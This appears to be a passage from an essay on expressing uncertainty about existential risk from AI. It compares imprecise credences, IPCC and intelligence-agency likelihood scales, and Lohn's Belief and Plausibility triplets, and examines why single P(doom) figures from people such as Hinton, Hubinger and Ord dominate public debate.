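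The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses coins to distinguish the balance of evidence (how strongly it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and has never seen a second coin tossed, should give heads a credence of 50% for both, but the credence for the first coin is based on much more evidence.

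Another toss would change the two credences by different amounts. A person who begins by treating every possible bias as equally probable should, after *h* heads in *n* tosses, have a credence of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in heads on the next toss. One more head therefore raises the credence from 1/2 to 2/3 for the untested coin, but only from 1/2 to 52/103, or about 50.5%, for the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence changes it little.

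Even a strict Bayesian can use a personal range to show how resilient an estimate is. A forecaster can say "5%, but after another month of work I expect to be somewhere between 2% and 12%". The range predicts the forecaster's own later credence, so anyone can check it after a month, unlike the 5%. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 it was above 10%. He hadn't offered that range as a forecast of his later views, but it would have been too narrow as one. The wider range in his footnote reached about 40%, so it left more room for the increase.

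A very low estimate can only be so tentative. As with the cruxes, a credence today should equal the average of the credences that might replace it, weighted by their probability. So someone at 0.1% can give at most a 1% chance to ending up at 10% or more, since 1% of 10% is already 0.1%. A sceptic can't consistently report 0.1% and add that a little more reading could easily raise it to 10%. Someone at 5% can be more tentative, and could give up to a 25% chance to ending up at 20%.

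### Sets of credences

Some philosophers think that resilience isn't enough, and that thin evidence warrants a set of credences, called an imprecise credence, instead of a single number. On this view, a person's credence in heads is exactly 50% for a coin they know to be fair, but spans the whole range from 0% to 100% for a coin they know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on.

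One of its examples comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what probability to give to the next object being toothpaste, and even 50% doesn't seem neutral. Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI may be more like this than like estimating the probability that a coin lands heads.

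People's choices also provide some support. When an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they want to maximise their expected winnings, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable, so no single set of probabilities fits both. The choices make sense for someone who gives red exactly 1/3, gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and dislikes unknown odds. This evidence is not conclusive, because some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than usually thought, and people's distrust of whoever offers the bet could also explain it.

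Carlsmith's range surrounded a best estimate, whereas someone with an imprecise credence of 1% to 20% thinks that no number in that interval should be singled out as the best estimate.

Such a range can be wide even when there is plenty of evidence, so readers can't judge the amount of evidence from its width. For example, the range may be wide because two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. Likewise, a researcher who has studied strong arguments on both sides of the AI debate and a newcomer who has read nothing might both answer "1% to 50%".

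Ranges can also follow from arithmetic. If two events each have a probability of 60% and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both occur could be anything from 20% to 60%. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making the probability of each premise conditional on the earlier ones, which requires him to judge how they are related.

### An objection from two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. The argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. The first wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The first bet is favourable to anyone whose credence is below 60%, and the second to anyone whose credence is above 40%, so a person with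 a precise credence will take at least one. But someone whose credence is the whole range from 10% to 80% may find neither bet clearly favourable, refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. For example, someone who knows that both bets are coming can plan to take both. This answers the charge that imprecise credences always lead to foolish choices. But anyone who needs extra rules to avoid such choices still has to specify them, which has proved difficult. One simple rule is to act on the midpoint of the range. Elga first thought that people who followed this rule would bet exactly as if they had precise credences, but he later accepted a counterexample and concluded that the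 rule was even worse than he had thought.

A more popular rule, called maximality, leaves many decisions open. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes it as a substitute for expected value, which isn't well defined for a set of credences. Under maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every credence in the set. In the example of the $4 billion safety measure, paying is better if the risk is above 4% and worse if it is below. An official whose imprecise credence runs from 1% to 9% may therefore buy the measure or not, even if that range represents the evidence faithfully.

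More evidence can also widen an imprecise credence, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose your credence in some claim is anything from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the truth tosses a fair coin out of sight and tells you only that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads was exactly 50%, but now it has to match your credence in the claim, so it too ranges from 10% to 90%. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, discuss the charge that dilation conflicts with the basic Bayesian principle that people should wait for free, relevant evidence before deciding. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, answer that similar effects arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not a special defect of imprecise credences.

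A survey or report can avoid most of this dispute by publishing both a best estimate, for readers who want to calculate an expected value, and a range, for readers who think that no single number is justified.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its report authors rate likelihood and confidence separately. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask them first to grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The report authors use these grades to assign one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They express likelihood, which, unlike confidence, is a probability, in words with fixed numerical meanings or, preferably, as a distribution or a numerical range.

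Under the rules, authors should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, in which case they needn't mention the confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their grades for evidence and agreement. They must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so a scientist who knew nothing about a question could not answer "50%".

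A chapter on existential risk from AI written under IPCC guidance would probably contain no probability, because experts disagree and Hadshar graded the observations of power-seeking as weak. It would report "limited evidence, low agreement", which is accurate but doesn't help someone decide how much to spend on prevention. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognise the importance of improbable disasters and encourage authors to quantify them where possible. That advice is hard to follow in any subject where the worst outcomes matter most and the evidence about them is weakest.

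Other parts of the guidance would suit estimates of AI risk with little change. When one finding depends on another, authors should rate their certainty about each separately. Carlsmith could have done this for his sixth premise, which he gave 95% although he hadn't thought about it very much. Authors should also consider writing down their own assessments before discussing them as a group, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

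Readers often misunderstand the scales. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but readers tend to take it to mean 65% to 75%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers adjust the meaning of such words according to how serious the outcome seems, which is a particular problem when the outcome is extinction. The teams that wrote the fifth report also interpreted the relationship between confidence and likelihood in different ways, and often did not make their interpretation clear.

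### Confidence levels in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive divides likelihood into seven bands and gives different meanings to several of the words the IPCC uses.

| IPCC term | IPCC range | Directive 203 term | Directive 203 range |
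|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

A probability of 60% is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale and "likely" on the scale intelligence analysts use. Neither scale is much use for small probabilities. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 has no term on the analysts' scale, and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, suggests that AI safety researchers adopt standard terms for probability ranges, especially in public. Standard terms could make ratings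 like Anthropic's "very low" clearer, but only if they distinguished one in a hundred from one in a million.

The directive says an analyst's confidence may be based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts who use a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Analysts should also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, name developments that would change their view, and explain how a new judgment differs from an earlier one. Carlsmith's revision to "more than 10%" would not meet the last requirement, because he gave no new credences for the premises.

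A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released five years later (NIU, 2024), shows how hard it has been to make confidence levels work. The 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed on the criteria. All emphasised the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials found it confusing when a report gave a likelihood and a confidence level together, which led to the rule about separate sentences. According to NIU, the 2015 changes did not end the confusion.

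People confuse confidence with likelihood partly because of everyday language. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* notes that people often use "confident" to mean "likely", as when a football fan is highly confident that a team will win. But the two concepts are also hard to separate in principle. One of NIU's examples is a low-confidence judgment that a country will almost certainly invade its neighbour tomorrow. This makes no sense, because nobody should be almost certain on weak evidence. It would be reasonable to judge, with moderate confidence, that the invasion is probable.

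Surveys of AI risk would have the same difficulty if they asked only for "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. A range of credences the respondent might later hold, or a scale that compares their certainty with their certainty about a fair die, gives readers at least some idea of what the answer means.

### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes a different way to separate what people know from what they don't. He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides that ignorance.

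He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to how strongly one should expect a star:

- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
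- One of the three visible sides has a star. If the unseen sides are similar, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance. In this theory, Belief covers only the support that the evidence provides. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This produces a Belief of 80% in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, since an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

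Lohn writes each assessment as a triplet of certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He converts a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which gives 1/3 for the die.

The same probability can come from different triplets. Lohn points out that 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where someone has all the information they need and considers catastrophe mostly implausible, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where someone knows almost nothing and has a Plausibility of 99.7%. He is right that policymakers would want to tell these apart.

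### Could 0.1% and 25% rest on equal Belief?

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose initial median estimates were about 0.1% and 25%. He shows that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The table gives his triplets and the probabilities that would result from splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

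| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet [C, N, I] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability from C/(C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Probability with ignorance split evenly | 25% | 50% |

The 250-fold gap depends on the conversion formula. Dividing C by C + N assumes that the information a person lacks would favour each side in the same proportion as the information they have. That is reasonable for the die if the three visible sides are a random sample, but much less so for the concerned experts in the example. They have only 0.2% of the relevant information, which splits 1 to 3, and their 25% assumes that the other 99.8% would split the same way.

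The formula fails when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. A triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] gives a probability of 100%, although the person has hardly any evidence. If the person has no evidence at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. He may mean that a person starts at even odds and multiplies them by the ratio of C to N, which gives 25%. But then the amount of ignorance doesn't affect the answer. If ignorance instead pulled the probability towards 50%, someone who was 99.6% ignorant would be close to 50%, not 25%.

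Splitting the ignorance evenly isn't neutral either, because it turns total ignorance about extinction into a 50% risk. But an even split shows how much Lohn's example depends on his choice of split. The two groups could still have equal Belief, for example with [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned experts. But the sceptics would then have to be almost certain there will be no catastrophe, whereas in Lohn's version they are half ignorant.

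Lohn claims only a mathematical possibility, and his claim therefore holds. He acknowledges that the reasons the groups give suggest different levels of Belief, since the fate of other species is evidence for a catastrophe and the slow pace of most change is evidence against one.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. If experts answer all three questions, nobody has to convert one answer into another. If an expert gives 25% but reports little evidence on either side, the estimate rests on something else, such as a general view of how new technologies turn out, and a reader can ask what that was.

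### When the rules for combining experts disagree

An analyst who combines triplets from several experts has further choices to make. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, the analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn also considers an intermediate case in which the experts claim to know everything, but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

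The analyst then needs a rule for conflicting evidence. If neither expert admits any ignorance, the conflict is the first expert's 15% times the second's 80%, plus the first's 85% times the second's 20%, for a total of 29%. Yager's rule counts this 29% as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
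|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The treatment of the remainder alone can change the combined Belief by a factor of ten. Dempster's rule also combines estimates of 15% and 20% from two fully informed experts into 4.2%, which looks strangely low, because it treats each estimate as independent evidence against a catastrophe. AI experts mostly read the same research and one another's arguments, so their evidence is far from independent. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's value to a fractional power, multiplies the results, and gives something more like an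 average.

Dempster's rule can produce even odder answers when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one doctor assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, and another assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with the rule makes a brain tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

Lohn calls the varied and sometimes paradoxical results an important shortcoming. He warns that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. The two measures may even be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have much less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication about what experts know.

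That aim depends on experts understanding the new questions. One of Lohn's suggested wordings is "How certain are you that this risk will occur?", which many people would probably answer with their probability. His alternative asks how strong the evidence is and seems less likely to be misread that way. Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, so it is unknown whether experts would answer the new questions differently from the old one. Researchers could test this by asking every survey respondent for a probability and giving each of Lohn's wordings to a random half.

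## Why do single numbers prevail?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed with him on X and put the probability of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Two weeks later, Harford (2026) called the term P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in a newspaper column, *The problem with P(doom)*.

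The programmer Tim Tyler apparently started using the term "p(doom)" on the forum LessWrong in about 2009. In a 2010 comment, he advised readers not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. The term spread well beyond AI safety circles in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

Nobody appears to have studied why people give a single number. Some of them have explained why they use numbers at all, but most other explanations are inferences from questionnaires, headlines and the way people talk.

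### Clearer than "significant risk"

The best-documented reason is that numbers are clearer than words. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that Carlsmith's reviewers filled in, calls even rough probabilities preferable to words like "plausible", "unlikely" and "significant risk". The philosopher Toby Ord likewise put numbers on the risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to convey his impression of them accurately.

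Risk estimates given in words, such as Anthropic's "very low", leave readers to guess the number. Another example is from September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Clarity is a reason to prefer numbers to words, but it doesn't favour a single number over a range, because "between 5% and 20%" is as clear as "10%".

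### One answer per question

After each premise, Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers "What rough probability would you place on the following claim?" A footnote offers a definition of probability based on choices between bets. This definition gives a single number only if the person can always choose between the bets.

One reviewer of Carlsmith's report found it hard to give a probability for its central claim, because it wasn't clear which outcomes would count as permanent disempowerment. The same reviewer would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly, without the premise about a trillion dollars of damage. The reviewer still gave 15%, 50%, 30% and 75% for the last four premises, and 0.4% overall. Carlsmith's public table lists the reviewers' numbers, but the doubts appear only in the full review.

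Questionnaires and scoring rules call for a single number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) note that the mathematics of scoring rules treats a forecaster's true belief as a single value, when it tends to be a wide range. These formats plausibly keep single numbers in use, though this is an inference. The survey respondent who gave ranges anyway did not appear on the chart. Some designers of these formats may also accept the Bayesian argument that a single probability already reflects a person's uncertainty.

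### Easy to list and repeat

A single number is also easy to compare and report. A public database of existential risk estimates records Ord's "1 in 6" for all risks over the next century as "17.00%", along with an annual risk of 0.19%. His warning about precision is in a separate notes column.

In September 2026, reporters repeated Hubinger's figure more accurately than his deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline as "within the next decade", as he did, in the text but as "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticises the 10% for sounding scientific and lending authority to a wild claim, and gives the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. The headline and Shendruk's article also have "10%" in places where Hubinger said "greater than 10%".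 Since the date changed within days, a range with an explanation attached probably wouldn't stay intact much longer, but this too is an inference.

Numbers can also be repeated without their definitions. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes a chart with an estimate of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities. The estimate comes from Saeri and colleagues' panel, but the panel also counted large financial losses as catastrophic.

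### A sign of which side someone is on

Narayanan and Kapoor think claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment to a cause. People who worry about AI have made the same complaint on their own forums. These are impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how often people choose a number for this reason.

The host of a debate series about AI risk asks guests for their p(doom) because it quickly shows where they stand, even if the answer contains only about one bit of useful information. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, he found that their disagreement about policy became much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. A range adds little to this kind of sorting unless it extends into both camps.

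Harford adds that people make forecasts for small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation. None of these uses needs a range. But this is his interpretation, and some people who state a number may just be answering the question they were asked.

### Hinton's 10–20%

Public figures sometimes give ranges. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given 10–20% several times. The table shows what he was estimating, as reported by Fortune, Storyboard18, NDTV Profit and 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview he gave the Guardian.

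| Occasion | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, after he left Google | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None reported | About 10% |
| Interview reported by Fortune | AI takes control away from people | None reported | 10–20% |
| CNN, December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None reported | 10–20% |
| BBC, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
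| The Guardian, October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |

Hinton gave the same range, 10–20%, for a takeover and for extinction. The two estimates could be consistent if he thinks nearly every takeover would kill everyone, but he may also be using the range loosely for several bad outcomes.

His 10–20% is also narrower than the full range of probabilities he finds plausible. In the interview that Fortune reported, he called it a "wild guess" and said that the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said on the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. When the interviewer repeated only the 10%, he confirmed it.

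Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's estimate was based on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. Whether the figure is 10% or 20% hardly matters for that purpose, because people should refuse the ride either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone comparing his estimate with someone else's.

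Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Scribner. The range could express his uncertainty about the right number. He could also mean 10% if governments regulate AI well and 25% if they don't, or 10% for extinction and 25% for a broader set of disasters. The 15-point difference would measure the benefit of good regulation only if the two ends represent different policies. Scribner's article doesn't specify which he meant, and other lists of p(doom) figures usually don't explain their ranges either.

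### Ord's factor of three

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise: "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". He also wrote that each figure could easily be a factor of three higher or lower.

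For AI, a factor of three in each direction gives a range of about 3% to 30%. That range covers roughly one order of magnitude, so the two caveats are consistent. The same factor gives a range of about 6% to 50% for his total of 1 in 6.

Ord also explained why he didn't think larger disagreements were very important. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 isn't so far from his 1 in 10, because moving from one to the other doesn't take much evidence. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so the evidence only has to be 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. In his view, either probability would make AI a key global priority. If so, a reader doesn't need the range to decide whether to take the risk seriously, but might need it to decide how much to spend on it.

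*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people could anchor too strongly on his figures. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Later forecasters might start from those medians and adjust them only slightly, especially if they are rewarded for predicting one another's answers. Estimates could then become more alike without anyone learning anything about AI.

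### Can a government justify acting on 10%?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a probability isn't credible just because someone states it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is similar enough to extinction from AI. They can also use a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for losing control of AI.

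That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the chart. They can make this argument only because the Forecasting Research Institute published more than the medians.

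A good track record could make up for the lack of an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that proving the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

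These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only the thousand or so questions with a true probability below 1% would matter, so a contest about rare events alone could expose the error with far fewer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the error undetectable. Their other objection is stronger, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

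The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that Harford describes, tries to get closer to events that people can observe. In it, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. As with Manifold's markets on smaller AI disasters, readers still have to judge how much the small disasters reveal about the large ones.

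The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned companies from openly releasing AI models, it would owe the people who lost out a better reason than a forecaster's guess. They accept AI risk forecasts as academic work that may also help private decision-makers.

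Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower.

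### What happens when people refuse to give a number

The main reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. A Metaculus employee pointed out that critics who call the risk "negligible" or "not urgent" are also making an estimate, in words that readers will interpret differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate existential risk from AI reliably, because there are too few past cases and too little theory. This also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which compares the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions. When a commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that claim, they promised to defend it in a later essay, but any defence will face the same lack of evidence and theory.

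Decisions also require weighting the possible outcomes. Officials who refuse to pay for a safety measure act as though the risk were too low to justify the cost, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable, but it is a view about which mistakes are worse, and officials still have to judge how likely each mistake is.

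They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Nobody needs an exact probability to support such a policy. The same commenter replied that governments should also check whether the policy is good enough if the risk is high. A cheap measure might help if the risk is negligible but be inadequate if it is high, and governments would then have to consider the probability to choose between that measure and a more expensive one.

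Other people can also find mistakes more easily when estimates are given as numbers. The Metaculus employee imagined someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person also gives such an attack a 1% chance. The three figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "negligible", "worrying" and "unlikely" instead, nobody could have found the error.

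### Would a range answer the critics?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing cases and theory applies to ranges as well as single numbers. An estimate of "3% to 30%" is based on no more past cases than "10%" is, and it might even look more scientific.

Many people who worry about AI but dislike p(doom) object to how much a bare number leaves out. One of them had met people who put their p(doom) near zero because they expected AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand humans alive for science. Listeners can tell that "I'm worried about AI" is vague, but they may not notice that "40%" is vague too.

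A bare number also omits what the speaker expects people to do about the risk. Someone may say 5% because they think advanced AI is harmless, or because they think it is so dangerous that governments will surely slow it down. If governments took the 5% as reassurance and did nothing, the second person's estimate would rise sharply.

A single number also doesn't show how the speaker reached it. A pessimist might start at 99%, learn of a promising safety technique and come down to 90%. The 90% sounds alarming, even though the evidence this person has seen is reassuring and cut the odds of doom by a factor of 11. Another person might reach 50% by their own reasoning, then lower it to 10% because experts they respect are less worried. If someone then averages that 10% with the experts' figures, the experts' views count twice.

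A range would address only the complaint that a single number hides personal doubt. The estimate would still need a sentence or two of explanation next to it to define the outcome, state what people are assumed to do, and separate the speaker's own reasoning from other people's views.

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some numbers if they came with enough explanation. They want forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind each forecast so that policymakers can decide whether it is justified well enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency, even though they don't trust its estimates. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers.

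Harford describes a case where even an accurate forecast would not have been enough. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He asks whether people who exchange p(doom) figures are starting a serious conversation about AI or avoiding one.
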